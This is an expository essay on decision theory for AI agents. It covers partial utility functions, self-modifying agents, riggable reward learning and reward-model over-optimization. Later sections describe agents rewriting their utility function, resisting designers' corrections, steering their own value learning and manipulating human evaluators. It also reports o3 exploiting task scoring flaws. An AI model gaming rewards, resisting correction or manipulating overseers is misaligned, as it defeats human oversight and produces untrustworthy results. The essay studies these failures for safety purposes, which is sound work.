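Exclusion rules out a plan whether the chance of the night is 1% or 20%. It is useless to an agent like AIXI, which would have to exclude every plan because it assigns some probability to every computable course of events.

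Assuming the worst takes the probabilities into account, but it requires a floor, and the choice can depend on where the floor is. With a floor below −96 instead of −50, the driver would prefer the valley road to the forest. The prior expectation needs no floor, but it gives her no protection if her friends are hardier than she is. If the night is really worth −40 to her, the pass is worth 0.

She might also leave out the gap and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The pass would then be worth 10, because an early arrival is the only result left. This rule is dangerous to give an agent, because a driver who knew that the night was worth −20 could raise the pass's value from 4 to 10 just by making sure that nobody could judge the night.

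The first three rules all complete the partial function, since excluding a plan amounts to giving the unscored history a utility of minus infinity. An agent that follows any of them therefore has a score for every history it imagines. If the agent needs only a bound on a history's utility, it can leave that history unscored.

An agent can also be wary of unfamiliar histories without always assuming the worst about them. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a variant of AIXI whose actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior also allows for a reward of −$L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent is confident that −$L$ won't turn up in familiar situations, but it has much less evidence about new ones.

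Let $L$ be 99, and suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step. It considers a new scheme that would earn 1 per step, but assigns probability $p$ to the scheme earning −99 per step forever. The scheme is worth $1 - 100p$ per step, so the agent rejects it if $p$ is above 0.2%. If its best plan is worth −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor, who may be a human operator or a trusted AI policy. If every available plan carries the same risk as the scheme, this happens once $p$ reaches 2%. The mentor only has to know something safe to do, and doesn't have to recognize every possible catastrophe.

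The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps at which it does clearly worse than its best mentor goes to zero. They also prove that, when the agent acts on its own plans, it does not trigger any event that a short program could recognize unless a mentor has triggered it first. They assume that the agent's mixture includes the true environment. Like AIXI, the agent can score any imagined history exactly, but it cannot reliably predict its rewards, so its prior allows for a very low one.

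### Histories that never end

An agent that may live forever has to evaluate infinite histories, but it can imagine only a finite part of one. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For an infinite history $\omega$, let $\omega_{1:n}$ be its first $n$ steps. The function $u$ is continuous if, for every $\omega$,

$$u(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega'),$$

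where $\omega'$ runs over all infinite histories that begin with those $n$ steps. In other words, the best and the worst ways of continuing a history get closer together as its beginning gets longer, so a long enough beginning nearly settles the utility.

Discounted reward is an example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, the total can be at most 10, and rewards after the first 44 steps add less than 0.1. When there are finitely many actions and percepts, any continuous utility function has such a depth for every margin of error, and the same depth works for all histories. A planner can stop its search at that depth and know how large the error can be, although a tree 44 steps deep is far too big to search in full.

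Now let a history be worth 1 if the agent ever returns the borrowed book and 0 if it never does. This function isn't continuous, because however many steps pass without the agent returning the book, the history may still turn out to be worth 0 or 1. No finite search can therefore distinguish an agent that is late from one that will never return the book.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the danger with nearly the same example as Mennen's, in which acting at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, so waiting one more step is always better. Utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because that history is worth 0, yet after any finite wait the agent can still get almost 1.

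With discounting, the agent in the example has an optimal policy. If the discount factor is 0.9 per step, acting at step 3, 4 or 5 is worth 0.486, 0.492 or 0.472 respectively, so the agent should act at step 4. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. The utility function for the late book is discontinuous, but if the agent can return the book now, doing so is an optimal policy.

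An agent that can score every history may still be unable to choose between policies if its utilities have no upper limit. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers agents that give positive probability to every computable environment, as AIXI does, and whose utility depends on their percepts. Suppose such an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it sees. A program $n$ bits long has a weight of about $2^{-n}$, but the largest number of paperclips that a program of that length can produce grows faster than any computable function of $n$. Infinitely many programs therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge. These programs can ignore what the agent does, so this happens for every policy. de Blanc proves that the expected utility is always infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to compare policies.

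He suggests a bounded utility function as the simplest remedy. Wyeth and Hutter's agents already have one, because every continuous utility function is bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts.

### Histories that break off

Some programs in AIXI's mixture return a few percepts and then either halt or run forever without further output. Suppose three programs fit everything the courier has seen, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. The first predicts an open pass, the second predicts snow, and the third returns nothing more. The probabilities of an open pass and of snow are then 2/3 and 1/6, which leaves 1/6 assigned to neither. No algorithm can find and remove all such programs in advance.

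On one reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. The history ends at that point, so the utility function has to score finite histories as well as infinite ones. In reinforcement learning, the usual score is the total reward received so far, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 at every step after death. If an agent's rewards are all negative, dying then has higher utility than surviving. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied this consequence in 2016.

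Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when the agent is likely to die. They propose that the missing probability can just as naturally be interpreted as ignorance, where the world goes on but one of the agent's models has stopped predicting it. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations.

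The agent can calculate each policy's expected utility under every distribution and choose the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this minimum with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. The result is the same as if each history that breaks off had the utility of its worst infinite continuation.

Their "perilous" environment shows how much the reading matters. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 and receives a reward equal to the number of the action. After action 2, however, there is an even chance that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. An agent that always chooses 1 gets

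$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1.$$

An agent that always chooses 2 receives its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. On the death reading its value is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so it does better to choose 1.

The worst-case rule reverses the ranking if 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. Let $V$ be the value of always choosing 2. Half the time the agent receives its reward, which contributes 1, and then faces the same situation at half the weight. The other half of the time its model falls silent, and the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1. So

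$$V = \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac12 V\right) + \tfrac12 \times 1, \qquad V = \tfrac43.$$

The table also shows the result of rescaling, and the result of the worst-case rule when lower rewards are possible in principle but never occur in this environment.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
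| Worst case, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, lowest possible reward −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it out and rescale | 1 | 2 |

The percepts the agent receives are the same in every row. An agent that uses the worst-case rule may therefore change its policy because a designer has added 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if its environment never produces that reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case rule gives the same values as the standard value function when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, which is why the first and third rows match.

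They also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead. There is some reason for a little pessimism, because an agent can't steer towards good results in a future it can't predict, so it should expect that future to turn out worse than one it can steer. But it should still expect a roughly average result, which is usually far better than the worst case. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose agent has the same gap, count a missing reward as 0 and expect their results to hold for rescaling or any other default between −$L$ and 1.

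The worst-case rule has a technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the worst-case value of a policy from below if the utilities are continuous and never negative, and if programs can approximate the utilities and the probabilities from below. Such a program might print 1.1, then 1.25, then 1.32, approaching the true value without exceeding it, but nobody can tell from the output how close it is. A program can approximate the value of the best policy in the same way.

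On the death reading, the estimated value may not be a lower bound when some rewards are negative. A program that has returned nothing for an hour may still return a percept a minute later, so the estimated probability that the history has ended can fall as the computation continues. If the agent would rather die than go on, its estimated value then falls too. Under the worst-case rule, a new percept can only eliminate possible continuations, so the lowest remaining utility never falls.

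An agent still can't choose an action from lower bounds alone, because an action with a bound of 1.2 may turn out to be better than one with a bound of 1.3. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result doesn't directly improve on known results on computable approximations to AIXI. The death reading allows preferences that the worst-case rule can't reproduce, such as preferring that a history end rather than continue in any way.

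### Planning with a partial function

The gaps discussed so far came from missing experience or from models that stopped making predictions, but gaps can also come from the people who specify the goal. Wyeth has posed an open problem about a utility function that scores only the histories we can confidently judge. The problem is to formulate a version of AIXI that plans to maximize this function, or to show that the idea is incoherent. He thinks the second outcome is perhaps more likely.

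Nobody seems to have solved the problem. None of the posts Wyeth published between July 2025 and August 2026 mentions partial utility functions in its title, though that is weak evidence. In July 2026 he helped start AIXI Labs, a safety research organization. Its announcement doesn't mention the problem, and its plans draw instead on Cohen's work on cautious variants of AIXI.

A good argument supports Wyeth's suspicion. If nothing limits the missing utilities, assigning a large enough utility to any unscored history that is more likely under one plan than the other can reverse the ranking of the two plans. AIXI's mixture gives some probability to every computable course of events, so almost any two plans will differ in this way, and the agent could rank hardly any of them.

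If utilities are bounded, the agent can rank many plans. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The histories the agent can evaluate contribute 0.70 to a plan's expected utility, and there is a 5% chance that the plan leads to a history it can't evaluate. The plan's expected utility is then between 0.70 and 0.75, so it is better than any plan whose expected utility is at most 0.69. The agent may be unable to rank plans whose ranges overlap.

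An agent that cannot evaluate some histories violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, but it need not be incoherent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can still represent incomplete preferences, with one gamble better than another only if all the functions agree. For a partial utility function, this set contains every way of assigning the missing utilities within the bounds.

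An agent that can't rank some of its plans can end up worse off when it chooses repeatedly. Suppose the driver knows only that the night in the car is worth between −50 and −10, so she can't rank the pass against the valley road. She sets out for the pass. A friend suggests the valley road, and she agrees because it is no worse as far as she can tell. Then someone offers to let her switch back to the pass for a toll of 1. The pass with the toll is worth between −3 and 5, which she can't rank against the valley road either, so she agrees again and ends up with her original plan, minus the toll.

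She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is definitely worse than one she has given up. This requires her to remember what she gave up, which is easy for an agent that keeps its whole history. So the idea looks coherent with a bound, but the agent will often face several plans it can't rank and will need some other way to choose between them.

### Outcomes that have to be lived through

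The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people have gaps like these in their own utilities, and that the gaps affect some of their most important choices. In one of her examples, you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it are delighted, but they say no human can understand what it's like. Her main real-life example is the decision to have a first child.

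She points out that people usually make such choices by imagining what each life would be like for them, because how much they value a life depends, at least in part, on what it is like to live it. But people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them. Someone who has never been a parent therefore can't assign a value to being one, even if she knows a good deal about the cost of childcare and how little new parents sleep. Without that value she can't compare expected utilities, no matter how detailed her representation of the history is.

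The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that she can treat her own utility as another fact she is unsure of. Suppose she values her life without a child at 5. Based on what parents like her have said, she thinks there is a 60% chance that being a parent would be worth 12 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −4. The expected utility of having the child is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 4 = 5.6, which is slightly more than 5, so she should have the child. She should not if the chance that being a parent would be worth 12 is below about 56%.

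Pettigrew's reply refutes the claim that the agent can't compare the two lives. To plan, she needs to know how much she would value an experience, and she can have evidence about that without knowing what the experience is like. Someone who has never tasted durian has good reason to order something else if nine out of ten people with her tastes couldn't swallow the fruit.

Paul objects that what holds for most people may not hold for this person. That is true, but patients face the same difficulty when they choose a treatment based on trial results. This difficulty makes the probability less certain, and in a choice this close it may leave the two lives unranked, but other people's reports still give her some evidence. Paul also objects that someone who makes such a personal choice from other people's reports, against her own sense of what she wants, isn't choosing authentically. This may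 be a good reason to deliberate differently, but it doesn't show that a comparison is impossible.

She suggests that people could instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, a question they can answer in advance. Their answer still gives the unknown life a score, but one based on their curiosity rather than on how well the life will go.

The reply works much less well when the experience changes what a person wants. Suppose the woman now cares mostly about her work and her solitude, and by her present utilities life as a parent is worth 2 and life without a child is worth 5. She also knows that if she had a child, she would come to value life as a parent at 12. She is certain of all these numbers, so credences about her utilities don't help her. She should remain childless if she uses her present utilities (5 against 2), but she should have the child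 if she scores each life by the utilities she would have while living it (12 against 5).

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person in this position should average the utilities of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If we leave out the past and give the future self a weight of $w$, life as a parent is worth

$$2(1-w) + 12w = 2 + 10w,$$

and she should have the child if $w$ is more than 0.3. The two selves' utilities also have to be on a common scale, as with the courier's two tables. If the future self's 12 is only 4.8 on the present self's scale, no weight between 0 and 1 would favor the child. She can learn from other parents how her wants are likely to change, but they can't tell her how much those future wants should count now.

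## What goes wrong when an agent plans on an estimate

The courier's estimates can change between planning and acting, much as a parent's utilities can. When he gave the first payment table a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, he valued the valley road at 4.5. Suppose he can ask a colleague which table applies. She answers "the second table" whatever the truth is, and he always believes her. If he asks, he will become certain that the second table applies, take the valley road and value it at 8.

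The valley road is worth 4.5 by his present estimate, whether or not he calls. This is right, because the call changes neither the payments nor the road he takes. But if he scores each imagined future by the estimate he would hold in it, calling seems to raise the value of his day from 4.5 to 8, so he will be willing to pay up to 3.5 for the call.

When his truthful employer is on the phone, the present estimate misleads him. The last column below shows what he would actually earn on average if his present probabilities are accurate.

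| Before he sets out | Value by the later estimate | Value by the present estimate | Average true payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He calls nobody | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| He calls his employer | 5.2 | 2.47 | 5.2 |
| He calls the colleague | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

### Scoring a goal that will change

Heinisch encountered this problem in *universal agents and utility functions*. A real agent stores its utility function in memory, where it may change by accident, because a programmer corrects a mistake, or because the agent rewrites it. She pictures a screen that shows the agent's current goal and may later show a different one. Her three agents differ in which displayed goal they try to satisfy.

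| Agent | Function that scores the future |
|---|---|
| Present-goal | The one on the screen now, which it assumes will stay |
| Step-by-step | For each step, the one on the screen at that step |
| Hindsight | The one on the screen at the end |

She tests them with the Simpleton's Gambit, a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. The agent is offered maximal utility at every future step if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action. Suppose the maximum is 1 per step, and the agent expects 0.6 per step if it refuses but gets 0 in the present step if it accepts. With $n$ steps left, the step-by-step agent expects a total of $0.6n$ from refusing and $n-1$ from accepting, so it accepts if at least three steps remain. The hindsight agent always accepts, because only the final function counts. The present-goal agent does not foresee that it will act differently afterwards,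 so its choice depends on whether its present function refers to the change.

If the change is unavoidable, the step-by-step agent cares only about the step it has left. The hindsight agent has no reason to prefer any action, since every action leads to the maximum score.

Heinisch rejected the hindsight agent because it would rewrite its goal whenever it could, and the present-goal agent because it plans for opportunities it will not take. That left the step-by-step agent, and she invited readers to find its flaws. A commenter pointed out a serious one, which is that if such an agent can influence its later functions at all, it will steer towards functions that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch agreed that it would often accept the gambit, and compared it to people who choose bliss over the power to achieve anything.

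Another commenter proposed an agent that predicts its later choices but judges them by its present utility function. If the simpleton would score 0.1 per step under that function, then with ten steps left the agent values accepting at 0.9 and refusing at 6, so it refuses.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version that a utility-maximizing agent would accept. The reward is larger than anything the agent could otherwise get, so the bargain is good under the agent's existing utility function. In Heinisch's version, only the new function assigns the result such a high value. The entry also notes that an agent that wrongly believes it is being offered the good bargain will accept, receive very little, and be unable to do anything about it.

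### Proofs about self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied three similar agents. At each step, an agent chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will have at the next step. Let $u_t$ be its present function and $u_{t+1}$ the next one, and let $\pi$ be its present policy and $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy it will follow after the change. The agents value an action by

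$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}], \quad Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}], \quad Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}],$$

where each $V$ continues the same pattern over later steps. The hedonistic agent lets each new function judge. The ignorant agent keeps the present function as judge but overlooks the effect of a change on its own conduct. The realistic agent keeps the present function as judge and foresees that effect.

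In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and discovers a bug in the interface that lets a certain command replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that proper play earns 0.5 per step on average, random moves earn 0.1, and the discount is 0.9. Suppose also that the agent can make one last good move in the same step as it changes its function.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it |
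|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. The hedonistic agent can act optimally by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it may act only to survive and keep receiving that score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to any modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only modify itself into agents that act equally well by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

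Hibbard had already proved that an agent will leave its utility function alone if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem drops that condition, so the realistic agent may rewrite itself to run faster, for example, and designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each action would do to its own code and evaluates the consequences correctly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether the incentive to preserve one's goals carries over to agents that are part of their environment. The doubt is reasonable, because an agent that slightly misjudges one modification may become slightly worse at judging the next. If each of 100 modifications reduces its performance by 1%, it ends up with about 37% of its original performance. The theorem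 also doesn't cover changes an agent makes to its percepts. A realistic chess player might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports who won.

### The price of judging by today's function

A realistic agent protects its original utility function, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues point out two further problems. An agent that learns values by periodically replacing its function with a better one will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. An agent may also remove its own tendency to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

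The courier suffers the same loss when he values the call to his employer at 2.47 and refuses to make it. An agent loses nothing by protecting a utility function that is certainly right, but it may lose something by protecting an estimate.

An agent can learn, however, without replacing its utility function. The estimated utility $\bar u(h)$ in Dewey's rule is a fixed function on histories, and it already takes into account what the agent would learn in each one. A realistic agent with this function would phone the employer, because $\bar u$ gives a high score to the history in which it phones her and acts on the answer. It would also protect $\bar u$ from change, including the part that determines what counts as evidence. So it would welcome an answer about the payments but resist a designer who tried to correct $\bar u$ after noticing that the agent was trusting the wrong colleague.

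Armstrong proposed an agent that is indifferent to the change instead. It maximizes one function until an approved transition and another afterwards, and it gains nothing by causing or preventing the transition. Subtracting 3.5 from the value of every future in which the colleague has persuaded the courier would make him indifferent in this way, and the call would be worth 4.5 again. The same method would remove the 0.7 he gains by calling his employer. An indifferent agent does not resist correction, but it also has no reason to seek it or to repair the telephone if it breaks.

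### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong also found that scoring each future by the estimate the agent would hold in it isn't safe in itself. Suppose his agent, which can make one cake or cause three deaths, already knows the answer will be "cake" but keeps its probabilities at one half each until it asks. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

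To prevent this, he first requires that no action change the expected probability of any candidate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is correct}) \mid a\big] = P(u \text{ is correct}).$$

The employer's answer passes this test. The courier expects his probability for the second table after the call to be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, the same as before it. The colleague's answer fails because it would always raise the probability from 0.3 to 1.

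An agent can meet this requirement and still avoid learning what is right. Suppose it can make three of whichever is easier, cakes or deaths, but only one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier thing, worth 1.5 on average. A reliable source offers to tell it that the right thing is the harder one. After hearing this, it would make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right whether or not it listens, so the equation still holds. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as the fact that deaths are easier to cause.

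Armstrong and colleagues later turned these requirements into a theory. They represent a learning process as a probability $P(R \mid h)$ for each reward function $R$, given a complete history $h$. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with, and riggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ alone determines the probability of each reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about $\mu$:

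$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

In their example, a child learns whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that both parents would give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent only reveals that answer. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, since the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

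The process can also be unriggable but influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The two careers are then equally probable whichever parent the child asks. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact determines which career is right until the child asks one of them.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, over a large enough set of possible environments. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabeling of the reward functions will make the agent choose such a policy. For instance, suppose asking the mother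 lowers the reward by 1 whatever the right career is. The child still asks her, because the banker's reward of 10, less 1, is still more than the doctor's reward of 1.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so this is not rigging. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

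Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid. The money is one square north of the agent, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the right career is, by definition, the one the mother would name. They trained a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and a counterfactual agent, whose goal is the career the mother would name if the agent went to her.

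| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, unknown to the agent | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent walks over to ask her before collecting the money. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", it avoids them and goes straight for the money, because without an answer it still gives banking a probability of one half. When their answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer.

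The counterfactual agent illustrates a general repair. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the function itself. If the instructions instead refer to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. The agent then has to work out what would have happened in its absence, and somebody has to define in advance what counts as an answer from the right person. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So designers who want to keep correcting the process have to accept some risk that the agent will steer the corrections.

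The courier can repair his own mistake more simply. His colleague gives the same answer under both tables, so the answer is no evidence for either. His probability for the second table should therefore stay at 0.3. Under his later estimate, as under his present one, her call is then worth 4.5 and the employer's call 5.2. He can safely score each future by the estimate he would hold in it, as long as his estimates follow facts that he cannot change by asking.

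### The best of many estimates

Even with unbiased evidence, an agent that compares many plans and takes its estimates at face value will be disappointed. Suppose 100 plans are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. It would be about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000, although the chosen plan is always worth 0. The errors average out over all the plans, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and high estimates tend to contain upward errors. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

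Searching is still worthwhile if the plans differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, on average. The agent gets less than it estimated but does much better than it would by choosing at random.

Even this can fail when some of the plans are unfamiliar. Suppose the agent considers 50 familiar plans, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The true values vary equally in both groups. The best-looking familiar plan scores about 2.3 and is worth about 2.2, but the agent nearly always chooses the best-looking unfamiliar plan, which scores about 7.1 and is worth about 0.7.

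An agent that knew how reliable its scores were could correct for this by shrinking each score towards the average, slightly for familiar plans and by nine tenths for strange ones. It would then compare corrected scores of 2.2 and 0.7 and choose well. More generally, if each estimate is the expected true utility given everything the agent knows, including the raw score, the chosen plan is on average worth exactly what the agent expects. Planning goes wrong when the agent treats a model's uncorrected output as such an expectation.

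Some errors are also much larger than we would expect from a normal distribution. Suppose the agent's reward model is exact except for one plan in a thousand, chosen at random, for which it returns 100 whatever the plan is worth. The true values again average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans compared | Chance of finding a faulty score | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
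|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 100.0 | 0.0 |

More search improves the result at first and then ruins it, while the score keeps rising.

Millidge describes this kind of failure by saying that a planner effectively acts as an adversary to its reward model. It pushes the model into situations unlike its training examples, because finding a strange plan that the model overrates is often easier than solving the problem. He adds that the planner does the same to an imperfect world model, even if its utility function is perfect. The driver might know the exact worth of every journey and still choose a road that exists only on her map. None of this requires hostile intention, since the planner in the table only compares numbers.

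Millidge expects plans that exploit noise in the reward model to be incoherent, which would limit how much damage a planner could do, and he finds some comfort in this. The table only partly supports his view. An agent that in effect picks a plan at random achieves little, but if the faulty scores all belong to one kind of plan, the agent will pursue that kind consistently.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when an AI system is likely to exploit a helper model with such weaknesses. The risk is higher if the helper provides the signal that the main system learns to maximize than if it does something largely separate, such as inspecting the main system's internals. The risk also grows with the computing power available for finding an exploit. A reward model inside a planner is therefore close to the worst case, because the planner uses it to score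 every plan and tends to favor whichever plan the model overrates most.

### Over-optimization in practice

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall of true value with language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with human judges would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They had it compare pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those comparisons, and then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies. One method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score of that answer followed

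$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Since $d$ is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 2.9 for 10,000, a hundredfold increase in search moves the answers only half as far again. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall.

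The experimenters could check the gold score at any time to see when to stop, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. But even the gold model was only an estimate of what people want.

By 2025, agents were finding errors in the scoring of real tasks. In June 2025, METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported that in about 30% of its attempts at a set of machine-learning research tasks, OpenAI's model o3 got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or the task setup. On a second set of more varied software tasks, it did so in 0.7% of attempts. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program, but instead it found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed.

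METR suggested that the difference arose because o3 could read the entire scoring function in the research tasks, though the tasks also differed in other ways, such as difficulty. If METR is right, an agent can find errors in a scoring function much more easily when it can evaluate that function in advance. Similarly, the courier can look for mistakes in his employer's payment table only if she lets him see it.

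### Pessimism, quantilizing and further questions

A cautious planner can score each plan with several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose it has two models like the one in the last table, with independent random faults. The chance that both give a plan a faulty score of 100 is then one in a million. Among 10,000 plans, the chance of finding such a plan is about 1%, and the chosen plan is worth about 3.8 on average instead of 0.

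In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this in a setup like Gao's, with a quarter of the training labels wrong. When they selected among generated answers, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement between the models almost eliminated over-optimization and improved performance by up to 70%. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If both models in the example had the same faults, the lowest score would also be 100. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that reward models in a group often share errors, so combining them reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

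In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proved that picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers suffers from over-optimization when $n$ is large. They also designed a pessimistic alternative whose performance does not decline as $n$ grows. However, a pessimistic agent may reject a good plan merely because it is new.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the search instead of correcting the scores. The agent draws plans from a trusted source, such as the plans a person might suggest, ranks them by estimated utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q$ = 10%, one in a hundred plans in the top fraction has a faulty score, so the agent's choice is worth about 1.74 on average, however many plans it draws. With $q$ = 1%, the average rises to about 2.4. With $q$ = 0.1%, plans with faulty scores fill the whole top fraction, and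 the agent's choice is worth nothing.

The quantilizer picks any given plan at most $1/q$ times as often as the trusted source would. If one in a million of a person's plans would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with $q$ = 10% has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking such a plan. This guarantee holds even if we don't know where the reward model is wrong, but it is weak if disastrous plans are common in the source. It also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes one step at a time. Over ten steps with $q$ = 10%, a disastrous sequence of actions could become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted source. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then the source has to supply whole plans.

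Millidge suggests giving the reward model a measure of its own uncertainty. Far from its training examples, a well-calibrated model's uncertainty would be so high that the agent would have almost no preference between actions, and he thinks this is almost certainly safe. That seems too optimistic, because a driver on an unfamiliar road who has no preference between braking and accelerating is not safe. The agent also needs a default action that is safe in situations it doesn't understand, or someone to hand control to.

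The agent could ask for more evidence before it acts. In the example with 100 worthless plans, a second, independent estimate of the top-scoring plan averages 0 instead of 2.5. Averaging the two estimates would still give 1.25 on average, so the agent should trust only the second one. In the example with 10,000 plans, about ten have a faulty score of 100. If the agent describes its plans, highest score first, to someone who can judge them correctly, she will reject the faulty ones, and the next plan will be worth almost 3.9.

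That is worth asking her ten questions, but the method works only while her judgment is independent of the search. If the agent learns to predict her answers and looks for plans she would wrongly approve, her mistakes become as easy to exploit as the reward model's. The agent may also influence her answers. Armstrong lists ways an agent could do this, such as asking when people are tired, using ambiguous words, or choosing hypothetical cases that invite the reply it wants.

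### Turner's objection to optimizing evaluations

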